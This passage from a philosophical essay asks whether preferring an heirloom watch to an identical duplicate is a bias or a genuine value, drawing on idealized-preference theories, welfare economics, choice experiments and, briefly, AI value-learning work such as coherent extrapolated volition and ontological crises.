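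This is the closest experiment to the stolen watch, because the two options feel the same. Participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, which is a serious flaw, though only one of the 73 wrote in their explanation that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that Boris gives up nothing by living the real life, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case something else matters too. The result therefore suggests that people think reality might be worth something, but it doesn't show how much. The woman's $400 does put a price on the original, but she named it knowing which watch she would be left with, so it may partly reflect how sad she would feel.

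### Would she want the original back?

The experiments are about whole lives, so they don't directly show whether people care about original objects. Status quo bias could lead someone in the experiments to refuse an offer, but the woman with the watch never received one. The bias could still affect *our* judgement that the thief harmed her, if we dislike the swap simply because it is a change.

De Brigard's trick can test whether the woman is only attached to the way things are. Suppose someone tells her that she has been wearing the duplicate for ten years and that the original is in a bank vault. If she only wants things to stay as they are, she will keep the duplicate. If she asks for the original, she probably cares about what her father wore. Researchers could easily ask people the same question about an imaginary keepsake.

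The philosopher Basil Smith explains De Brigard's results differently. He thinks people are reluctant to leave the machine because they would lose particular people and places, and that wanting to keep them is perfectly reasonable. This looks like the preference for originals, although the people in the machine were never real. Participants would have been attached to what they had lived with, wherever it came from. By the same reasoning, after ten years the woman might be attached to the duplicate as well as the original, and want both.

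Weijers's 2019 surveys come closer to a choice between originals and copies. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that would give them more enjoyable lives, including time with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, and 42% accepted. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% accepted. Weijers concludes that reality matters less to us than relationships do. The figures also fit the idea that people want the originals but would rather have copies than nobody. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on their families, but it is hard to know whether they did.

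In a footnote to *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers says that a child's first baby shoes can be very valuable to a parent because of the happy memories they bring back, but that it would be irrational to prefer them to something that would bring more joy, other things being equal. This follows only if the shoes are valuable solely for the joy they bring. The woman would reject that assumption, so he can't use the footnote to show that she is biased.

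### Wronging someone without harming her

The thief wronged the woman whether or not he harmed her. He took her property, deceived her, and treated her wishes as an obstacle. A man who secretly reads his neighbour's diary wrongs her in much the same way, even if she never finds out and he never tells anyone.

People often don't distinguish being wronged from being harmed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that most of us don't sharply separate morality from well-being, and some people who refused Nozick's experience machine said they had responsibilities to others. So the feeling that the stolen watch made the woman's life worse may partly be disapproval of the thief.

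Suppose next that the friend who manages her affairs makes the swap, rather than a thief. He accepts the stranger's offer of the duplicate and $300, and pays the money into her account, where she assumes it is a tax refund. A hedonist has to say he did her a favour, since she feels the same about the watch and has $300 more to enjoy. On the desire theory, he left her about $100 worse off, because she wanted $400 for the trade. But even someone who agrees with the hedonist about her well-being can object that the watch was hers and that she had already said no.

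Hedonists who are also welfarists can't make that objection, because welfarists think that well-being is ultimately the only thing that matters morally. They can criticise the friend for risking that she would find out, or for getting into a bad habit, but not for the swap itself. This seems a serious difficulty for combining the two views. It doesn't count much against hedonism alone because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself.

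### The jeweller's mistake

Harm is easiest to separate from wrong in a case with no wrongdoer. Suppose the woman has a duplicate of her watch made to wear on holiday, and the jeweller accidentally mixes up the two and sells her back the duplicate as the original. Later she gives away the original, believing it is the duplicate. Nobody has stolen anything, lied to her or shown her any disrespect.

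If the watch is swapped by accident rather than stolen, the answer is the same on each theory of well-being. A desire theorist still thinks the owner has lost what she wanted, and a hedonist still thinks she has lost nothing. The reader's reaction may change, though. If the sense that something bad has happened to her fades once there is nobody to blame, it was probably about the thief. Nagel's and Kagan's examples don't allow this check, because they involve betrayal and nobody can be betrayed by accident. The watch is a better test in that respect, although so little is at stake that any reaction to it is likely to be faint.

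Stephen Darwall has suggested that what is good for a person is what somebody who cares about her ought to want for her sake. Suppose a friend of hers, who isn't responsible for the mix-up, discovers it years later. He could buy the original back and exchange the two watches while she is out, without telling her. If this took five minutes, he might as well do it, for the same reason that Boris might as well choose the real life, and that would tell us very little. But if it took a day's drive, a hedonist would have to say he was wasting his time. Anyone who thinks he should still go, purely for her sake, believes that she has been missing something.

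## Would the preference survive full information and reflection?

A friend who secretly spends a day retrieving the original is acting on what the woman would want if she knew about the jeweller's mistake. Many philosophers think that a person's good always depends on idealized preferences like this one, rather than her actual preferences. Idealized preferences are what she would want for herself as she is, if she were fully informed and reasoning well. If these philosophers are right, it seems simple to test whether the woman's refusal to swap is a bias by giving her all the facts, letting her think, and seeing whether she still refuses.

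The main motive for such theories is that people often want the wrong things because they lack information. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. It seems wrong to say that pineapple would do him no good just because he doesn't want any now.

### Versions of the informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody praising or scolding her. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this. He expected the process to weaken desires that came from false beliefs, untypical examples or childhood deprivation.

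In Peter Railton's version, a person's fully informed self acts as an adviser. Railton describes a sick traveller, Lonnie, who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this adviser would want him to want in his actual condition, not on what the adviser would like to drink.

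David Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it. On his view, something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions, which mainly means imagining it fully and accurately. Michael Smith adds that a fully rational person would make her desires fit together, and he expects fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances. The woman and her brother could still want different watches, because Smith allows people's tastes to be part of their circumstances.

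Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to AI, proposing that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would give him what he asked for but wouldn't help him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

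An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips. People might well agree that a daughter should be free to keep her father's watch, even though they would probably disagree about how much it is worth.

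### Running the test on the watch

If the woman refuses because she thinks the watch contains something of her father, she is in Fred's position. Learning the facts, including the debunking explanation of her feeling, should remove the belief and whatever it added to her price. The price needn't fall to zero, because a preference can outlast the belief that started it. For example, a man who took up running to cure an illness he never had may keep running because he loves it.

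The theories disagree more if her reluctance is a processing error, because then she already knows there is nothing special in the watch. The repeated exposure to the facts that Brandt requires might wear the reluctance away, as exposure often does with a phobia. But if it persists as a visual illusion does, Brandt has to call it rational. Railton's adviser could know that the reluctance will never go away and still want her to ignore it, much as we might urge a nervous friend to get on the plane.

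A basic preference might not survive full information, even though it doesn't rest on a false belief that the facts could correct. Full information includes a vivid sense of the alternatives, which can change what a person wants. The woman might imagine wearing the duplicate for thirty years, knowing what it was, and find that she didn't mind. More facts about the watch's past could also change her preference, because its past is what she cares about. She might want the watch less if she learned that her father hated it and wore it only to please an aunt, or want $1,000 to swap it if she learned that he was wearing it when she was born.

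Someone who thinks the watch has real value will say that Brandt and Railton have the explanation backwards. On their theories, the watch is good for her because her informed self would want it, whereas he thinks her informed self would want it because it is worth having. For him, the test is at best evidence of the watch's value, so if she stopped caring about the watch after long reflection, he could conclude that the reflection had gone wrong.

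Asking whether the preference would survive full information and reflection is a good way to detect false beliefs. It is less useful for distinguishing between the other interpretations, because an error can persist through reflection and a preference can disappear even if it involved no error.

### Explaining the cause and asking again

Nobody has full information, but a researcher can supply some and see whether the preference changes. The researcher could ask the woman for her price, point out that the duplicate has every physical trace the original has, explain why people come to feel that touch leaves something behind, and then ask for her price again. If it fell from $400 to $300, the $100 difference probably depended on something she now doubts. A control group should hear an equally long talk about something irrelevant, because people may lower their price just to avoid looking foolish.

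The survey at the Grayson Perry exhibition came close to testing whether the preference survives full information. Telling visitors about the looms before they answered made little difference to what they said about his essence. But they learned only how a factory had woven the tapestries, not where their own feelings about essence might have come from. The survey also asked each visitor only once.

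If the woman still wanted $300 after the explanation, she might be happy with her preference, or it might be an error she can't shake. To try to tell which, the researcher could ask whether she would take a free, harmless pill that made the two watches feel the same to her. Most people who are afraid of flying would presumably take a pill that removed their fear. If the woman would decline hers, she shows reflective endorsement, which means she still approves of the preference after considering what it is and where it came from. This is close to Lewis's wanting to want, and it bears on whether she has reason to disown the preference.

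She might also decline because she is reluctant to change anything about herself. The researcher can check for that by asking her brother, who doesn't care which watch he has, whether he would take a pill that made him care. If both prefer to stay as they are, their answers are weaker evidence about watches than they seemed.

Asking about a preference can also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that their answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. People also tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain. A woman who has just turned down $300 may therefore be more attached to the watch than she was an hour before. It would help to give some participants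 the explanation before they name any price, so that they have no earlier answer to stick to.

### What "this very watch" refers to

Some facts challenge the preference differently, by casting doubt on whether it is about anything. The woman might say she wants this very watch, made of the same matter her father wore, but physics makes it hard to say what "the same matter" means.

Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If they were like coins, there would be four possible arrangements, and in two of them the particles would be in different states. In quantum physics, those two count as the same arrangement, so two particles of light have only three. Two electrons have only one, because they can't share a state. Experiments agree with these counts, and the usual conclusion is that exchanging two particles of the same kind doesn't produce a new situation. If so, an electron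 has no identity of its own that would make it *the* one her father touched.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discusses artificial agents that face a similar problem. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that make up its model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and not clearly defined. The agent hasn't changed its mind about temperature, but it can no longer work out which outcomes it wants.

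De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. A function φ assigns each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states. The value of *s* is then the average of U over φ(*s*), where U gives the value of each old state. De Blanc chooses φ and a second function from old states to new ones so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says it doesn't cover every kind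 of model and would take too much computing for large ones.

Applying it to the watch gives a stranger result. Suppose the woman's old model has one state in which the original is in her drawer, worth 1, and another in which the duplicate is there, worth 0. A new model could predict everything she will ever see with a single state, "a watch of this description in the drawer". The closest translation would split that state evenly between the two old ones, so keeping the watch and swapping it would both be worth 0.5. She would become indifferent even though no one had shown that her preference was a mistake.

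A defender of originals can reply that this model wrongly leaves out the past. Even in a quantum description, there was a stable pattern of matter on her father's wrist, and each stage of the pattern gave rise to the next until it reached her drawer. The pattern can persist without particles that have identities, just as a wave can cross a lake without keeping the same water. Her father replaced most of his own atoms during the years he wore the watch, and we still think she loved the same man throughout.

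This reply saves the preference, but she still has a decision to make. The machine that made the duplicate had to scan the original, so a causal chain runs from her father's wrist to the duplicate as well. She has to say that the original's continued existence counts, while its use as the model for a copy doesn't. She might also have to say how many parts a jeweller could replace before the watch stopped being the one she wants, and the survey about the rebuilt boat suggests that well-meaning people would disagree. Physics doesn't rank the two chains, so a fully informed version of her would know more about each but would still have to decide which one matters.

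### One informed self or many

If the informed self has decisions to make, there may be no single answer to what she would want. David Velleman raised a related objection to Brandt in 1988, that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how she pictures it. A film of her father winding the watch and a note that he wound it 9,000 times might tell her about the same habit, but the film would probably raise the price she puts on the watch by more. Asking her to picture the facts "as vividly as possible" doesn't settle which pictures she should see.

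Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his examples is the first kiss. To know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, a person would have to experience them all, but after the first she could no longer experience any of the others as a first kiss. Similarly, nobody can know from experience both what it is like to have kept the watch for a lifetime and what it is like to have sold it at thirty and forgotten it.

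Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the problem for larger choices, such as between a religious and a secular life. Each life would make us different people, with different loves and hates, and we would come to value some of what we found in it. Swapping a watch would hardly change anyone that much. Still, a woman who keeps it may become the one who looks after the family's letters and photographs, while a woman who sells it may become less sentimental about everything, and each might be glad of how she turned out.

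The limits that full information removes may be part of why the woman cares about the watch. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". She treasures the watch partly because she can't see her father any more and is slowly forgetting him. If she were fully informed and could recall every hour they had spent together, she might have no use for a keepsake. Railton's adviser handles this better than Brandt's therapy does, because the adviser considers what would be good for the woman with her bad memory. But the adviser then has to take seriously a need that he doesn't feel, and he may see her attachment to the watch as childish.

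Sobel has since defended idealization against another critic. He wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remain the most plausible theory of well-being available, though he hadn't answered all the objections to them.

### Why anyone should idealize

That critic was Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, and the paper's main example also involves a watch. We check a watch's battery before relying on it because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. Someone who insists on improving them seems to assume that there is already a right answer for them to match, as there is on the real-value reading. Enoch grants that theories based on actual desires give absurd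 results, but thinks that patching them for that reason alone is ad hoc.

The objection weakens one of the attractions of these theories. Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that it is appealing to think a person's good depends on something in herself, since otherwise it isn't clear why she should take an interest in it. The more her informed self differs from her actual self, the weaker that connection becomes.

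Sobel replies that idealizing corrects the person's picture of what she is choosing. He compares it with a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and might change their order in case a trace of toothpaste has affected the taste of the first one. The tester needn't have any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, and only wants her to taste the ice cream as it really is. Sobel says that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, for the thing as she wrongly imagines it rather than for the thing itself. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

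Sobel's reply works well for a woman who imagines that something of her father is in the watch, because the watch she wants doesn't exist. But once she knows that nothing of him is in it, and that he did wear it, she wants the watch as it is. Learning the rest of physics wouldn't make her desire match the watch any better. His reply therefore gives her a reason to correct her beliefs about the two watches, but little reason to defer to a being who knows everything.

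Ice cream testers also often hide which flavour is which, so that only the taste can affect the answer. Doing the same with the watches would be a serious mistake. If a researcher hid which one was the original, the woman would have no preference between them, but only because she lacked the one fact she cares about.

### The order of the lessons

Even if everyone agreed on what the woman should learn, the result might depend on the order in which she learned it. Suppose that reading her father's diary would double the premium she puts on the watch, and that a course on the psychology of contagion would lower it by $300. Her premium starts at $400. If she reads the diary first, it rises to $800 and then falls to $500. If she takes the course first, it falls to $100 and then rises to $200. She learns the same things either way, but if the stranger then offers her the duplicate plus $300, she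 refuses in the first case and accepts in the second.

Brandt might answer that she should go over everything repeatedly until her price settles. With these numbers, repetition moves the two women's prices further apart. The woman who always starts with the diary ends her second round at $700 and her third at $1,100, while the other has no premium left after the second round. A real diary would affect her less by the tenth reading, so the prices wouldn't keep growing like this. But they would converge only if each round shrank the difference between them, and there is no general reason to expect that.

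A theorist who thinks that idealized preferences *make* things good for a person has no independent right answer to check them against when deciding whether reflection has led her astray. He can rule out blows to the head and hypnosis because they don't inform her of anything. A moving novel that contains no false statements and reliably makes its readers despise keepsakes is harder to classify. A reader's approval afterwards doesn't settle whether the novel taught her something or merely changed her. A hypnotist who made her indifferent to originals could also make her grateful for the change. Reflective endorsement in general has this weakness, since almost any process can produce a person who approves of having gone through it.

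She could choose the procedure herself, in advance. But she may be as torn about that choice as she is about the watch, and she might reject the procedure once she saw that it would make her give up something she loves. Or she could proceed in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. That would rule out sudden conversions, but many steps that each seemed reasonable could still lead to preferences she would find appalling today.

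It may not matter much if the versions disagree a little. If nine out of ten would keep the watch, somebody acting for her has a fair idea of what to do. Yudkowsky calls the amount of disagreement "spread", and thinks that when there is too much of it, an AI in its early stages should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

He also measures "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree to a short-distance wish once somebody explained it, as Fred would about the boxes, but she would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people should go only a short distance when acting on a friend's behalf, partly because they are so inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees,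 his choice should stand.

The friend has to answer the stranger tonight and can't explain the facts to the woman first. To justify selling the watch, he would have to be confident that she would immediately agree with the sale once she heard them. He has little reason to think so, because she has owned the watch for years and has already turned down $300. Yudkowsky also thinks that a distant, wiser self's warning against an action should count for more than its instruction to do something specific. If the friend can imagine one well-informed version of her who is delighted with the $300 and another who is horrified, he should give more weight to the horrified one.

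## How do welfare economists decide which choices are mistakes?

The friend can't consult an ideally informed version of the woman, but he knows some of the choices she has made. Economists who judge whether a policy makes people better off usually rely on people's choices too. If a man buys tea whenever he could have had coffee for the same price, they conclude that tea is better for him, at least by his own standards.

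That inference fails when choices depend on how the options are presented. Suppose the woman is wearing her father's watch when the stranger offers her the duplicate and $200 for it, and she refuses. A week later she leaves the watch with a jeweller for cleaning. When she returns, both watches are on the counter, correctly labelled, with the stranger's $200 beside the duplicate, and the jeweller asks which she wants. She takes the duplicate and the money. Her options were the same both times, so unless she changed her mind during the week, her choices can't both show which was better for her.

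The difference between the two days is a frame, a feature of the presentation that changes the choice without changing the options. People respond to frames even with objects that have no special history. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which they gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would take for it. They asked other students, who had no mug, how much cash they would take instead of one. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money, but the typical owner wanted about $7 and the typical student without a mug about $3.

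This is the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that giving up something you have feels like a loss, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. But the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake. Owners may exaggerate what a mug is worth to them, or choosers may underestimate how much they would like having one.

### Ranking only what she never reverses

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank a person's options without first deciding which of her choices to believe. They write a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is the frame, which might be the time of the choice, the way somebody lists the options, or a label that marks one of them as the status quo. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. They then define an "unambiguous choice" relation, P*, as follows:

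x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

Option x is unambiguously better for a person than option y only if, in every frame that counts as evidence, she never chooses y when she could have had x.

Suppose the woman wants more than $400 to swap the watch when it is on her wrist, but would accept anything over $150 at the counter.

| Cash with the duplicate | Watch on her wrist | Both on the counter | Ranking |
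|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Original | Original | Original is better |
| $200 | Original | Duplicate and cash | Neither is better |
| $300 | Original | Duplicate and cash | Neither is better |
| $450 | Duplicate and cash | Duplicate and cash | Duplicate and cash is better |

"Neither is better" doesn't mean that the two are equally good. If the original were exactly as good as the duplicate with $200 and also exactly as good as the duplicate with $300, those two offers would have to be equally good. But she would always rather have the duplicate with $300.

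The ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose a were unambiguously better than b, b than c, and c than a. A person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because an unambiguously better option would always be available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. A trader therefore can't get a planner who follows the ranking to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking that compares more options must sometimes overrule a choice the person actually made.

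The stranger's $300 lies between $150 and $400, so the friend can't say whether selling would make her better or worse off. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their method sometimes gives no answer. To get one here, he needs a reason to disregard what she did on one of the two days.

### Features of the watch and features of the choice

The method depends on which facts count as part of the option and which as part of the frame. If the fact that her father owned the original is part of the option, the original and the duplicate are different options, and she can prefer one to the other. If it is only part of the frame, like a dish's position in a cafeteria, there is just one option described in two ways, and her $400 is a framing effect by definition. An economist could therefore settle the dispute about originals without noticing, just by classifying this fact.

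Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice for her. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car. "Chosen by her on Tuesday" would no longer be true, so it is a feature of the choice. By this test, the watch's history is a feature of the watch, since her father wore it no matter who decides what happens to it. The feeling that the stranger is asking her to give something up is at least partly a feature of the choice.

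They add that economists may draw the line elsewhere, and that their method works wherever it is drawn. A critic who thinks the past can't matter may therefore treat the two watches as one option and call the premium a mistake, but he has assumed that conclusion rather than inferred it from her choices.

### Grounds for disregarding a choice

Bernheim and Rangel think the best reason to exclude a choice when judging a person's welfare is that she misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten their consequences, or predicted those consequences wrongly. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, and we treat this as a mistake rather than a preference for being hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from something other than the person's choices. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears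 all the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should rely on the choice he made after hearing the full description.

Welfare economists call a choice a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and her choices in other situations contradict it. The error is therefore about which options she thought she had. This definition is narrower than one that counts a choice as mistaken whenever a wiser person would have chosen differently.

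Suppose the labels have fallen off at the jeweller's, and the woman takes whichever watch has the $200 beside it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would exclude this choice first, because it is her least informed. The choice also doesn't conflict with her others. As far as she knew, each watch was equally likely to be the original, so anybody would have taken the one with the $200, however much they loved their father's watch.

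The rule therefore tends to favour choices people make with the labels on. It also casts doubt on choices between paintings with false "human" and "AI" labels.

The rule doesn't always protect the preference, because a person can read the label correctly and still misunderstand the watch. If the woman thinks something of her father is in it, she believes this both when she wears the watch and when she is at the counter, so all her choices about it become suspect. For people whose choices are nearly all excluded, such as patients with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who don't have the problem. Her brother's choices are a poor substitute, because he may care less about such things. It would be best to use the choices she makes after somebody has told her what the duplicate contains.

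If she has no such belief, the friend still can't tell which choice to go by, because she knew exactly what was on offer both times. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer would be another choice made in another frame, and he would need a reason to rank it above the others. In the mug experiments, by contrast, there may be a reason to leave some answers out. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared after they trained participants in the pricing procedure and kept their answers anonymous, so some of the original gap may have come from people misunderstanding the task.

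### Can an economist show that she wants the wrong thing?

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways a decision can go wrong. A person may misunderstand the options, may fail to pick the best one by her own standards, or may have the wrong standards. If the woman believes the original watch holds a residue of her father, she misunderstands the options. If she recoils from a swap that she herself thinks worthwhile, she fails by her own standards. If she knows the facts and simply wants the watch he wore, an economist can call her choice a mistake only by saying that her standards are wrong.

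The researchers doubt that anyone could prove that a person who understood everything, and chose the best option by their own standards, should have wanted something else. They say that many supposed examples turn out to involve a consequence the person overlooked. This supports reading her refusal as a basic preference, but it shows only that economists couldn't refute her, and a philosopher might still think she was wrong.

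Even the first two kinds of error are hard to detect. Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests for them in experiments with more than 4,000 people, mostly on choices between gambles. The first test checks whether people understood the task. It gave no reason to think that caution about small gambles was an error, but it missed many plain errors in tasks without risk. The second treats low confidence in a choice as a warning sign, and the third checks whether people choose the same way in a task where doing so would certainly be a mistake. The third test implied that caution about small gambles was an error, while the second implied that the absence of caution was.

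Both of these broader tests would be risky with the watch. If the woman hesitates over an offer of $390, she may only be close to indifferent, which was one reason people in the experiments reported low confidence. For the pattern test, an economist might check whether she also wants $5 to swap a $20 note in her purse for another. Because she means to spend the note, that would be a plain error, and he might suspect that the same habit had raised her price for the watch. But she may think the other note is a forgery. In the experiments, similar confusion about the comparison task produced much of the matching, and most of the matching disappeared among people who understood the task.

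### Evidence besides single choices

Other economists are more willing to question whether people's choices serve their interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's choices, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time. A buyer of celebrity relics may have been exposed to a lot of marketing. The woman hasn't, but she has little experience, because people rarely sell a father's watch more than once.

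To correct for inexperience, Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices people make after many rounds of practice. This suits traders, since John List found in 2003 that experienced sports card dealers showed little or no endowment effect. But a person who had sold a dozen family keepsakes might have become better at selling them but also stopped caring about them. Beshears and colleagues also suggest averaging the choices of similar people so that random slips cancel out. That works for people who want the same thing, and the woman and her brother don't.

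They would also let a person's own account of her goals count as evidence. This seems right for the watch, since "I want the one he wore" explains her refusal better than any price does. Still, people are not always good at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose from 13 pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. The model correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from their earlier ones, and 71% from the instructions alone. The gap is small, and the measure rewards predictions that repeat a person's errors, so the evidence that better predicts her choices may not be the better evidence of what is good for her.

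### The person inside the person

Welfare economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification" and reject it. They argue that it tacitly treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology and philosophy give little reason to believe such an agent exists.

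A purifier wants to know the woman's true premium for the watch, unaffected by whether it is on her wrist or on the counter. It isn't obvious that she has one. Better arithmetic won't tell her what the watch is worth to her, and setting aside her feelings about losing things might also remove some of her reasons for wanting it. The objection resembles the worries about a fully informed self, but it assumes less, because even if economists remove only ordinary errors, there may be no single answer.

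*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. It uses structural rationality to explain purification without a hidden reasoner. On this approach, an economist who says that the woman's two choices clash is applying a standard to her, not reporting what somebody inside her wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly describes a purified preference as an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual", which she can confirm or dispute. These replies answer the charge that purification invents an inner agent, but they don't determine a price for the watch, because she could make her choices fit together at $150 or at $400.

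Bernheim and Rangel avoid the inner agent by ranking options from choices alone, so they do not close the gap. Robert Sugden proposed a different standard in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). He argued that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get what they may turn out to want, whether or not their wants are coherent. By this standard, the stranger's offer is good for the woman whether or not she accepts it, and nobody needs to decide whether her refusal was a mistake.

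Sugden's standard is attractive for judging markets, where people choose for themselves, but it is harder to apply when the friend has to choose for her. He might reason that he should keep the watch, because selling it would close off more options for her than turning down one buyer would. That is a fair argument, but it works only because she might want the original, so he still has to consider what she wants.

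### Showing people their inconsistencies

One way to find out whether people regard a choice as a mistake is to show it to them next to another of their choices that conflicts with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students, and six standard rules of rational choice, such as the rule that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Participants said whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them, and around 85% did. Only about 10% wanted the reverse of a rule, so they weren't agreeing to everything. They then chose between gambles, and those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

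Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a choice and a rule, and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and dropped the rule 13% of the time. They left 37% of the conflicts as they were, perhaps partly because they were tired of revising.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) found a stronger effect with imaginary retirement investments. Among 237 students who took part twice, the rate of inconsistent answers to differently framed versions of the same question fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the rate of circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When invited to reconsider answers that were already consistent, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent answers, so they weren't just changing any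 answer they were asked to reconsider.

One kind of inconsistency, in which the students' choices depended on what might have happened but didn't, did not decline. This may be relevant to originals, because a person who prefers an original also responds to something beyond what she will physically have. But a missed chance at money is very different from a father's watch, so this is only weak evidence about originals.

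Later experiments have found fewer admitted mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the reversed rules, whose presence may have made the standard rules look better than they are. They also chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first adds a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The first looks better, but a single random number decides both, and one time in five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate that outcome may sensibly choose the second.

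Almost 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and didn't endorse the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new study with 451 people. They concluded that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, including the one about A, B and C. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules. If so, people who leave a choice unchanged don't always stand by it.

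As in the gambling experiments, a researcher could show the woman her two choices about the watch and ask whether it makes sense to choose differently at the counter. If she says it doesn't, and wishes she had kept the original, the friend would have some reason to go by her choice when the watch was on her wrist. That reason would be weaker than in the gambling experiments, where people may have failed to see what their choices implied. She has learned nothing new about either watch, and she might have revised the other way if the researcher had asked her at the jeweller's. She could also say that both choices make sense, because taking a watch off for a stranger feels like a small betrayal and picking one from a counter doesn't.

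Revision can only expose choices that conflict. If the woman asked for $400 in every frame, Bernheim and Rangel would rank the original above the duplicate plus $300, and a researcher would have no inconsistency to show her. Her price might still come from a processing error that affects her every time, and an economist would need another kind of evidence to find it. Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion about machines that learn what people want by watching them.

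## Can behaviour alone show whether it is a bias or a value?

Suppose the friend hands the stranger's offer to a computer program that has a record of every choice the woman has ever made. The program has to work out what she wants and answer for her.

Computer scientists call the first part of this job inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that score well. In the inverse problem, researchers start with someone's behaviour and try to infer the reward function she was pursuing. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they do this partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to give artificial agents a goal. In self-driving cars, for instance, programs infer what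 expert drivers care about and apply it on unfamiliar roads.

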